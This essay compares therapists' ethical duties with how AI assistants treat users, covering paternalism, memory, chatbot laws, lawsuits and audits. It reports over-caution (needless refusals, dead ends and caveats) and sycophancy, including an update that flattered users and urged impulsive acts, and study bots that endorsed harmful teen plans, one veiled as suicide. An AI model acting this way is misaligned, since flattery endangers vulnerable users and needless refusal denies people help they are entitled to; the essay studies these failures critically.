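Under the American Psychological Association's code, psychologists should benefit the people they work with and do no harm (Principle A), and respect people's right to self-determination (Principle E). The code doesn't rank the two principles, but Principle E adds that some people need special safeguards because their vulnerabilities "impair autonomous decision making". This suggests that psychologists have more reason to step in when a person's ability to decide is impaired than when the decision merely looks foolish.

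Philosophers draw a similar line between soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalism interferes with a choice that isn't free or informed. Hard paternalism overrides a free and informed choice for the person's own good. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if he knows the bridge is risky and still wants to cross, Mill would let him go, unless he is a child or delirious.

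Clinicians ask whether a person has capacity, which usually means being able to understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to them, reason about the options and state a choice. Capacity can come and go, and it is specific to a decision, so a woman with early dementia may have the capacity to choose a carer but not to sell her house. Clinicians presume that adults have capacity, and an unwise choice doesn't prove they lack it. An adult with capacity may therefore normally refuse therapy, medication or advice, even when refusing will do harm. The main exception is that the law may allow doctors to detain people whose mental illness makes them dangerous to themselves or others.

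An assistant has much less power than a therapist to override what someone wants. It can argue, decline a task or, in an emergency, prompt the provider to alert someone, but the user can usually still go ahead without it. Assistants have most often failed by praising plans when they should have refused to, and refusing would not have overridden anyone.

### Why it isn't enough to please the client

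Many people go to therapy because something they do keeps making them unhappy and they can't see what it is. A man who says every boss he has had was jealous of him may enjoy being told he is right, but he will probably fall out with the next one too. Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, blames a common belief that therapy is just harmless affirmation. Clients give their therapists emotional authority, so a therapist's approval of a bad idea can do more damage than a friend's. Clark expects many users to give an AI therapist the same authority.

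Therapists also find out more before they respond. Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, gave 17 licensed therapists and a set of chatbots the same messages from two invented clients. On average, the therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times and the chatbots 3.4 times. The chatbots made more suggestions (7.4 against 3.0) and gave more reassurance (1.6 against 0.2). They also wrote more than three times as many words, which could explain the extra suggestions and reassurance but not the smaller number of questions. The chatbots dated from May 2024, and newer ones may ask more. But an assistant that doesn't ask can't tell whether a plan is bad or the user has explained a good plan badly.

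### When assistants agree too readily

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

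Part of the cause was how OpenAI had trained the model. During training, the company adjusts a model to favour replies that score well on several signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A clinic would run the same risk if it promoted therapists based on how much clients enjoyed their last session.

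Before OpenAI released the update, a few expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it, and later called this "the wrong call". It also found that stored memories sometimes worsened the effects of sycophancy, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly. OpenAI's own published rules already discouraged sycophancy, and *SpecEval* (2025) cites the episode as an example of the gap between what developers promise and what their models do.

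Clark tested whether ten bots would reject bad ideas from distressed teenagers. Posing as three fictional teenagers, Clark asked each bot to endorse six proposals that any competent clinician would likely oppose. Only explicit support counted as an endorsement. Clark reports 19 endorsements out of a possible 60, but the study's tables add up to 20. The scores below come from those tables.

| Type of bot | Proposals endorsed, out of 6 | Average |
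|---|---|---|
| General-purpose assistants asked to act as therapists | ChatGPT 1, Gemini 1 | 1 |
| Bots marketed for therapeutic support | Life Coach Robin 1, Abby 1, Talkie 1, Earkick Panda 3 | 1.5 |
| Therapist characters on Character.AI | Shane 1, Psychologist by Blazeman 3 | 2 |
| Companions asked to act as therapists | Replika 3, Nomi 5 | 4 |

Whether the bots supported a harmful proposal depended at least as much on the kind of proposal as on the kind of bot. They usually spotted the danger in drugs and weapons but often missed harm that sounded like self-care. None of the ten bots supported a manic boy who wanted to try cocaine, and only one supported a boy who wanted to take a knife to school. But nine supported a depressed 15-year-old girl who wanted to spend a month in her bedroom, talking only to her AI friends. Some offered to draft a letter to her parents defending the idea.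 Three also supported her wish to join those friends "in eternity", apparently without recognising it as a reference to suicide.

This was a small study by one researcher, who chose the bots, pressed them for a clear answer and praised them for being supportive. Real teenagers might do the same, but the pressure probably raised the scores. The results also don't apply directly to adults. A competent adult may decide to spend a month alone, and a therapist would have no right to prevent it. The therapist still wouldn't call the plan "mature" or "bold", as some of the bots did.

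### When assistants are too careful

Over-caution is harder to measure, partly because the people it drives away leave no further messages to study. One example is the refusal that a psychologist in the study by Iftikhar and colleagues called abandonment. In March 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that GPT-5.3 Instant would produce fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, and said that the change reflected user feedback. This is indirect evidence of over-caution in personal conversations, since OpenAI didn't specify how much of the feedback concerned them.

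Some users may also have felt policed when ChatGPT began switching models during sensitive conversations. ChatGPT would say which model was in use if asked. Someone who had picked a model, mentioned a bad week and then noticed a change of tone could reasonably have felt watched. Evidence on how many people felt this way is mostly anecdotal.

Correcting a model that misses users' distress can easily make it respond with needless alarm, and vice versa. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts cut undesired responses by 65 to 80%, but this combined figure doesn't separate the two errors. A better test would use pairs of similar messages. For example, one man asks where to buy rope after saying he has lost his job and can't pay the rent, and another asks because he is moving house on Saturday. The model should respond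 to the first with concern and tell the second where to buy it. Providers should publish how often the model makes each error.

Long memory can help here, because an assistant that already knows about the van and the mattress doesn't need to treat a question about rope as a crisis.

### What providers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public set of rules for the company's models, compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who may object to a request but respects the user's final decision. In September 2025, Sam Altman put the company's aim more bluntly: "Treat our adult users like adults". *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes separate principles for teenagers.

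OpenAI's Model Spec puts care above what users want when it comes to reliance on the assistant, though it lets them override some other rules. In the October 2025 version, the rule against sycophancy is only a default, so someone who wants only praise for a poem can ask for it. The rule on "real-world ties" has the highest level of authority, so no user can change it. It says that the assistant "may not engage the user in any kind of relationship that undermines" their capacity or desire for relationships with people.

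The rule limits what the company's product does but doesn't override the user, who remains free to avoid people. Similarly, a therapist who declines to see a client every day isn't overriding the client. The rule still looks like hard paternalism because it applies even to a competent adult who would rather talk to an AI than to people. It would allow a housebound man with no surviving friends to have evening conversations with the AI, as long as they don't put him off the people he might still meet.

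The Model Spec also rejects cold referrals. When a user says they might kill themselves, a reply that begins "I am not a therapist" and offers a hotline number violates the spec. The approved reply responds to what the person said before giving the same number.

One example in the Model Spec shows how memory can make an assistant paternalistic. A user who is sick of his job and quitting tomorrow asks for a resignation letter. The approved reply reminds him that he was saving for a home and wanted a stable income, and suggests other options before drafting anything. The Model Spec treats simply writing the letter as a violation. Yet under the rule this example illustrates, the assistant should mention such a conflict briefly and then respect the user's decision. The assistant would do better to raise the savings in a sentence or two and include the letter, which commits him to nothing until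 he sends it. He may also have given up on the home since he last mentioned it.

Anthropic relies less on rules. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 as teaching Claude how to think as well as what to do. Anthropic says it explains its reasons because this is more likely to give the model good values, and concedes that Claude may not always live up to them. Explanations should help in situations that no rule covers, but outsiders can more easily tell when a model has broken a ranked rule.

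### Going back to a violent partner

Neither approach settles what to do when memory contains a wish the user no longer has. Suppose that in February Janelle tells her assistant that her boyfriend, Curtis, has choked her. The assistant helps her find a room across town, and she writes, "Don't let me go back." In June she asks for help writing to tell him she is coming home.

Janelle is a competent adult, and what she wrote in February doesn't bind her. Domestic violence advocates generally avoid telling victims what to do, because a controlling partner already does that and because leaving can be dangerous. They also don't withdraw help from someone who goes back. If an assistant refused to write the message, Janelle would be with Curtis and have one fewer source of help.

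But the assistant shouldn't write the message cheerfully either. Choking is a recognised warning sign of later murder, and the assistant should tell Janelle so and ask what has changed. It could offer to help her make a safety plan, such as agreeing on a code word with a friend and keeping some cash and her documents where Curtis won't find them. If she still wants the message, it should help her write it. The Model Spec's recommended answer to someone wondering whether to break up is "Only you can decide what's right for you". That suits a user whose feelings have faded, but it is too neutral for Janelle.

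If Curtis has threatened her, her choice may not be free, and soft paternalism would allow more interference. In practice, the assistant could do little except ask her about it and help her reach people who can protect her.

Its memory could also put her in danger, because Curtis may read her phone. Before mentioning February, the assistant should ask something that would look innocent to him, such as whether this is a good time to talk. It should also offer, before she moves back in, to delete the February conversations and everything it saved from them.

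### A flight to Iceland

The Model Spec describes a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels closer to universal truths and wants a cheap flight to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply encourages the user to rest and to talk to a professional or someone they trust, and it doesn't search for flights.

Suppose this user is Graham, who has bipolar disorder. He may be having a manic episode, a period of abnormally high energy in which people often sleep little and take risks they later regret. Mania can impair the capacity to make some decisions, including how to spend savings, so soft paternalism may be justified. But an assistant can't examine him, and people also stay up for two nights because of a deadline or a new baby.

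The assistant can still compare the two possible mistakes. If it holds off and Graham is well, he loses a little time or books the flight himself. If it books the flight and he is manic, he may lose money he can't spare and end up ill and alone in Reykjavik. It should decline to book tonight, tell him why, and offer to save the plan and look at refundable fares in a few days. This argument depends on the delay doing little harm and being easy to reverse, so it wouldn't justify blocking his bank card.

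Memory can help the assistant recognise the episode, since it may know Graham's diagnosis and how he usually writes. But knowing that a user is manic isn't enough to stop an assistant from endorsing a harmful plan. Clark told the bots that the manic boy had stopped his medication and that his parents and psychiatrist thought he was manic, and four of the ten still endorsed his plan to leave school and start a street mission. An assistant that knows Graham's diagnosis might also make the opposite mistake and treat every good mood as a symptom.

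### Forgetting a relapse

Ray has been off heroin for 14 months, and his assistant keeps count of the days. In January he wrote, "If I slip, don't let me pretend it didn't happen." On a Saturday in October he uses again, tells the assistant that night, and on Monday asks it to forget.

He wanted honesty earlier, and he may well have foreseen this request. But he is sober on Monday and understands what he is asking. He may be ashamed, or afraid that someone in his family will read the entry. Unlike a therapist, an assistant doesn't have to keep a record of the relapse. It should remind him once of what he wrote in January, and delete the entry if he still wants it gone.

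Before doing so, the assistant should also warn him that he has lost much of his tolerance and that a dose he used to take could now kill him. He needs that information on Monday whether or not the file has any record of Saturday. The assistant must not keep a hidden note for his own good, because he would then be confiding in something that had deceived him. It also shouldn't keep congratulating him on an unbroken run. It could ask whether he wants to restart the count or stop counting.

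### Instructions given in advance

Ray and Janelle each tried to control their later selves with a single sentence. The classic case is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Psychiatry has a milder version, the advance directive. In many American states, people can write one while they are well, saying which treatments they would accept in a crisis and sometimes naming someone to decide for them. States differ on whether a person can cancel the directive during the crisis.

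The case for following such a directive is strongest when the person has lost capacity, because it is then the best evidence of what they would choose. Graham could write one for his assistant in the spring: "If I've slept less than four hours two nights running and want to travel or spend over $500, show me this, ask me to call my sister, and don't book anything for 48 hours." In October he will probably say that he has never felt better and that the rule no longer applies. The assistant should follow it anyway, since he wrote it for this situation and it delays him by two days at most.

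Janelle's plea is different because she hasn't lost capacity and had set no terms. The assistant can remind her of the plea, if that is safe, but can't treat it as permission to refuse.

A good instruction would state which signs trigger it, what the assistant should do and when the restriction ends. The assistant should read it back when the user writes it, and ask about every six months whether they still want it. The user should be able to cancel it whenever the signs are absent. It should cover only reminders, delays and refusals to help with particular tasks. If Graham wants the assistant itself to message his sister, he should give separate permission and she should agree beforehand.

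Providers would also be tempted to abuse advance instructions. A language-learning service could ask new users to promise that they won't quit, then quote the promise back to them when they try to cancel. No advance instruction should make it harder for users to leave a product, to spend less on it or to delete what it has stored.

Assistants can also create such instructions by accident. When Denise refused advice in July, the assistant treated this as a lasting preference and still applied it in November, when her marriage ended. A refusal like hers should lapse after a few weeks or when something important changes. The assistant could then ask once whether she would like help finding someone to talk to, and she could say no again.

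## Who could enforce such norms?

Denise could have complained to a licensing board if a therapist had hinted at her marital troubles in front of Paul, but nobody licenses her assistant. Ohio, where she lives, was not among the twelve states that had passed a chatbot law by July 2026. She can complain to the provider, close her account or hire a lawyer. Therapists' codes have stronger enforcement than that, though fewer offenders are caught than clients might assume.

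### What stands behind a therapist's code

An American therapist answers to several bodies. The state licensing board investigates complaints and can order supervision or suspend or revoke a licence. A professional association can expel a member. A client can also sue for malpractice, but must prove that the therapist owed a duty of care, fell short of what a competent therapist would have done, and caused harm by doing so. A complaint to a board is free and requires no proof of harm, but the client receives no compensation from it.

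Supervision can catch problems before anyone complains. Trainees regularly describe their cases to an experienced clinician, usually for a year or more before they may practise alone. American states generally drop the requirement once a therapist is fully licensed, while the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy expects its members to have supervision throughout their careers.

The best figures on how well enforcement works concern sex with clients. Ken Pope pooled eight national surveys from the 1970s to the 1990s, in which 5,148 American therapists answered anonymously. About 4.4% said they had been sexually involved with at least one client (6.8% of the men and 1.6% of the women). The true rate was probably higher, because therapists who had been involved with clients had good reason not to reply. In one of the surveys, by Nanette Gartrell and colleagues, only 26% of the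 psychiatrists responded. Later surveys found lower rates, but by then some states had made such contact a crime, which may have deterred therapists from doing it or only from admitting it. The surveys are also old, and sex is the easiest violation to define.

Few of these cases reached a board. In Pope and Vetter's 1991 survey, about 12% of the patients had made a formal complaint. In Gartrell and colleagues' survey, 65% of responding psychiatrists had treated someone who had been sexually involved with an earlier therapist, but they had reported only 8% of the cases. Patients may be ashamed or still attached to the therapist, and confidentiality can prevent the next therapist from reporting without the patient's consent. Boards also pursue clinicians for harmless acts, as in the cases Gutheil and Gabbard collected.

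Much of this doesn't apply to an assistant, which has no licence to lose, no colleague who might notice a change in its manner, and no profession whose ordinary practice a court could use as a standard. But enforcement should be easier in one respect, because the assistant's provider usually has a transcript, while a complaint about therapy often comes down to one person's word against another's.

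### What American states require

According to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), state chatbot laws mostly share a structure. A few rules protect everyone, typically a notice that the user is talking to an AI and a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. A longer list of rules protects minors.

| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Notice at the start and every three hours; crisis referrals |
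| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Notice if users might think the system human; published crisis protocol; three-hourly break reminders for known minors |
| Oregon's SB 1546 | January 2027 | Similar notice and protocol; for minors, no simulated emotional dependence |
| Washington's HB 2225 | January 2027 | Notice at the start and every three hours, or hourly for minors; for minors, no excessive praise or discouraging of breaks |
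| New York's S9051B | January 2027 | For minors, no simulated companionship or flattery, and limits on memory |
| California's SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | For minors, memory off by default, time limits and a ban on encouraging emotional reliance; later, audits |

These laws may cover general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. California's definition, in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), includes any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for productivity, but Denise's assistant does much more than that. According to FPF's *The Rest of the West*, which compares the three West Coast laws, Oregon's definition depends instead on what a system does, including whether it retains information about users between sessions. Long memory therefore helps bring a product under Oregon's law. McQue's *Google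 is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get key products exempted.

People can sue under the three West Coast laws, for at least $1,000 per violation in California and Oregon, but only the attorney general can enforce New York's companion law. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day. By the end of August, ChatGPT's advertising alone was bringing in around $2.7 million a day, so OpenAI would earn back a day's maximum penalty in about eight minutes, and a court order to change the product would matter more.

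SB 1119, or Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His family blames ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill, which passed by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits under-18s to an hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. It also bars chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

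Under a new California law, when a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, a chatbot company must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, describes this less flexibly, as a requirement to alert parents. The company should not notify the parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm. This exception is sensible because some children are in danger from the parent.

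SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's duties toward known minors, including the break reminder. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the new protections start in July 2027. It therefore seems that California will have fewer rules for minors in the first half of 2027 than it has now.

New York's S9051B restricts memory the most. According to a summary the law firm Fox Rothschild wrote before the governor signed the bill, it bars replies to minors that use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. If a 16-year-old mentions on Monday that she has stopped eating lunch and asks on Wednesday for a diet plan, the assistant needs to take Monday's remark into account, but this rule would apparently forbid it. California's default is better because it exempts information needed to keep the child safe.

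In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who finds it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Penalties of up to $25,000 per violation might lead a cautious provider to make its assistant cold toward teenagers or exclude them.

### Limits on AI therapy

Illinois relies on professional licensing. The General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, from August 2025, aims to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Illinois bans AI therapy without clinician oversight*, AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself, interact directly with patients or detect their emotions. Licensed professionals may use it for support, such as appointment reminders, if they take full responsibility and the patient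 consents where required.

The act protects people from products presented as therapists. But a company can avoid the word "therapy" and sell much the same conversation, and the act does little for someone like Denise, whose assistant never offered to treat her. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots instead regulates how companies profit. It restricts the sale of what users type, requires clear labels on ads and forbids using the conversation to target those ads. These restrictions are close to a therapist's rule on conflicts of interest, and would be more useful if they also covered assistants that people confide in.

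### China and the European Union

China's AI companion rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and protect adults as well as children. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* explains that services offering sustained emotional interaction may not cater to users excessively in ways that induce dependence or damage their real relationships. Providers must send a reminder to anyone who uses a service for two hours without a break, and must warn users who seem too dependent. If a user is in real danger, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives.

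Companies must assess a service's safety when they launch it, when they make major changes to it, and when it reaches a million registered users. Provincial regulators review the assessments each year, and app stores can remove services that break the rules. Nothing in America comes as close to licensing. But dependence is not a separate category in the assessment, so a company could file a complete report that hardly mentions it. Ordinary work assistants are exempt unless they involve sustained emotional interaction, and it is unclear what happens when a user turns one into a confidant.

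The European Union has no law specifically on AI companions. Its AI Act requires providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. It also bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability, or social or economic situation, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It is unclear whether loneliness counts as such a situation. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million under the GDPR, partly for failing to check users' ages.

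A 2019 European directive on digital content comes closest to a rule about endings. If a company changes a continuing service in a way that makes it noticeably worse for a consumer, it must give reasonable notice, and the consumer can cancel free of charge within 30 days. The right to cancel doesn't apply if the company lets the consumer keep the old version. A ChatGPT user in the EU who found the service worse without GPT-4o might have been able to use this right, but the users who protested the model's removal didn't want to cancel.

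### Which clinical norms the laws resemble

| Legal requirement | Similar norm in therapy | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the system is an AI | Informed consent | Who profits, and who may read the conversation |
| Break reminders | Sessions of fixed length | Any real gap before the next conversation |
| Crisis protocols | Care for a suicidal client | Usually any follow-up |
| Limits for minors | Safeguards for vulnerable clients | Protection for vulnerable adults |
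| China's ban on inducing dependence | Avoiding harmful dependency | An agreed way to measure it |
| Europe's notice and right to cancel | Preparation for termination | Advice and referral |
| Europe's right to data export | A client's access to records | Probably the profile the software inferred |

Several norms from earlier sections appear in none of these laws. No rule requires an assistant to keep quiet about a marriage when the user's husband may be reading. Nothing requires a provider to ask again about help that a user refused months ago, or to help attached users through a model's retirement. American laws on manipulative farewells protect only minors. A draft of China's rules required an easy exit and responsible handling of shutdowns, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, but the final rules may differ.

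Some of these gaps are reasonable. A rule about tact would be hard for a legislature to write and for a court to apply. But a legislature could easily require companies to give three months' notice before withdrawing a model, or forbid a companion to plead with an adult who is leaving.

### Do reminders work?

Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, argues that people who know they are talking to an AI still start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment. This is plausible, but little direct evidence supports it, and knowing that ELIZA was a program did not put its users off.

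People may confide more when they know the listener is a machine. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people who believed a computer was interviewing them were less afraid to disclose things than people who believed a human was operating it. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo warn that reminders could also hurt isolated users, who may be having a bad night when they are reminded that nobody is there.

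Break reminders have a closer parallel in gambling. Michael Auer and colleagues studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on an online slot machine. After the message was introduced, about nine times as many people stopped at that point, but they were still only around 1% of those who saw it. A lonely person may be less willing to stop than a gambler who is losing money.

The timing is a more basic problem. Denise writes for about an hour most nights, so she would never see a reminder that appears after two or three hours. The rules target a single very long conversation, but dependency usually grows over many ordinary ones. A notice at the start of a conversation would reach her, but she already knows she is talking to an AI. It would be more useful to tell her once, in plain words, that the provider may change the model and that a court may order her to hand over what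 she writes.

### Would limits make people lonelier?

Restrictions can take away company that people value. As China's rules took effect, the two largest assistants, Doubao and Qwen, shut down the characters their users had built. Users had ten days' notice, even less than OpenAI gave for GPT-4o. Just Security reports that some had modelled characters on dead relatives and were now mourning them, while some parents of young children were relieved. Doubao's owner directed users to its companion app, Maoxiang, and smaller apps kept their characters. The rules therefore moved some of these relationships to other apps.

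In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) raises a related objection, that bans cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. But parental controls are a poor remedy for a child whose parents are the problem, and the harms researchers have documented so far may not be the most serious ones.

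In the trials described earlier, neither a colder model nor two weeks without an assistant made people lonelier. Limits on how an assistant behaves are therefore unlikely to do much harm, but we know much less about the effects of abruptly removing a companion someone has had for years. Lawmakers should regulate manipulation and conflicts of interest first. If they also restrict access to companions, they should give existing users a long transition.

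### What the lawsuits could settle

Most of the pressure on American providers now comes from lawsuits. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies settled several suits involving minors in January 2026 (New York State Senate, *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*). Settlements can compensate families, but they don't produce a ruling on what a provider owes its users.

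The suits against OpenAI may produce one. Raine's parents sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn them of the danger. OpenAI denies responsibility. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many private suits are now part of a coordinated proceeding in California. Four more followed on 14 October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, says they include one over the death of a 15-year-old.

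On the same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users and built dependency. False advertising is easier to prove than a breach of some new duty of care, but a provider could respond by promising less and leaving the product as it is. A therapist couldn't do the same, because a therapist's duty to clients doesn't depend on advertising.

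A negligence claim depends on what a reasonable company would have done, and no established profession yet exists to set that standard. Courts might look at what competitors do, or at whether a provider followed its own published rules. They might also borrow a standard from a licensed profession. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy, who say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. They allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. A court that agreed might hold its reply to a doctor's standard, but providers might then refuse to answer many harmless medical questions.

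Lawsuits also deal poorly with slow harm. Even if Denise did lose a friendship because of her assistant, she would find it hard to prove, and the damages would hardly cover a lawyer's fees. SB 1119 lets children sue over emotional harm only if it amounts to serious distress. The courts will therefore mainly hear cases about deaths, psychosis and violence, and providers may concentrate on preventing those and do nothing about ordinary dependency.

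Congress could set a national standard. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Whether users gained would depend on how much of the lost state protection the federal duty made up for. The Federal Trade Commission asked seven companies about their companion chatbots in September 2025, but nearly a year later the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

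### Substitutes for supervision

An outside audit could do part of a supervisor's work. SB 1119 requires one by January 2029 and every two years after that, though companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The company must publish a summary of the audit report, but it gives the full report to the state's attorney general only on request. An earlier version of SB 243 also required independent audits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the final text did not.

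Two years between audits is a long time for a product that can change overnight. SB 1119 requires an extra audit before a major update if the risk assessment shows more danger to children, but the company does that assessment itself. OpenAI's own tests did not detect the sycophancy of its April 2025 GPT-4o update, so they would not have triggered an audit.

An audit also needs a large sample. If an auditor reads *n* randomly chosen users' histories and finds no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 histories, that is one user in 1,000, or up to 900,000 of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. An auditor should therefore concentrate on the users most at risk, such as those who write late at night or have recently stopped mentioning their friends. These users also have the most to lose if a stranger reads their conversations.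 The auditor should need their consent, even though those who agree may differ from those who don't.

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. By January 2028, California's attorney general must set up a public system for complaints about companion chatbots. From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services. That count will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users are in distress or if the software refers more users who don't need help. American aviation has a better model. Pilots can report mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, and those who do so promptly can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. A similar system would let a provider's staff describe a near miss without first persuading their managers to publish it. It would still miss most slow harm, because someone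 who has gradually stopped phoning a friend is unlikely to think of this as an incident.

Clinicians can look for problems that users don't report. OpenAI set up an expert council on wellbeing in October 2025, but the company still makes the decisions, as it did when it overrode its testers' doubts in April of that year. A review board would be more like a supervisor if it could delay a release, saw conversations from several months of use, and published its reasons when the company overruled it. Its members would need fixed terms and pay that did not depend on their conclusions. The board should include some users, since clinicians may mistake a harmless habit for a disorder.

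Professional bodies can also advise developers, as the American Psychological Association did in a November 2025 health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps. The association cannot make a company follow its advice, but it has some power over psychologists who work there. Under standard 1.03 of its code, a psychologist whose employer's demands conflict with the code must point out the conflict and take reasonable steps to resolve it. A psychologist who helped write chatbot farewells designed to stop users leaving could therefore face a complaint under the code, which does not cover engineers doing the same work.
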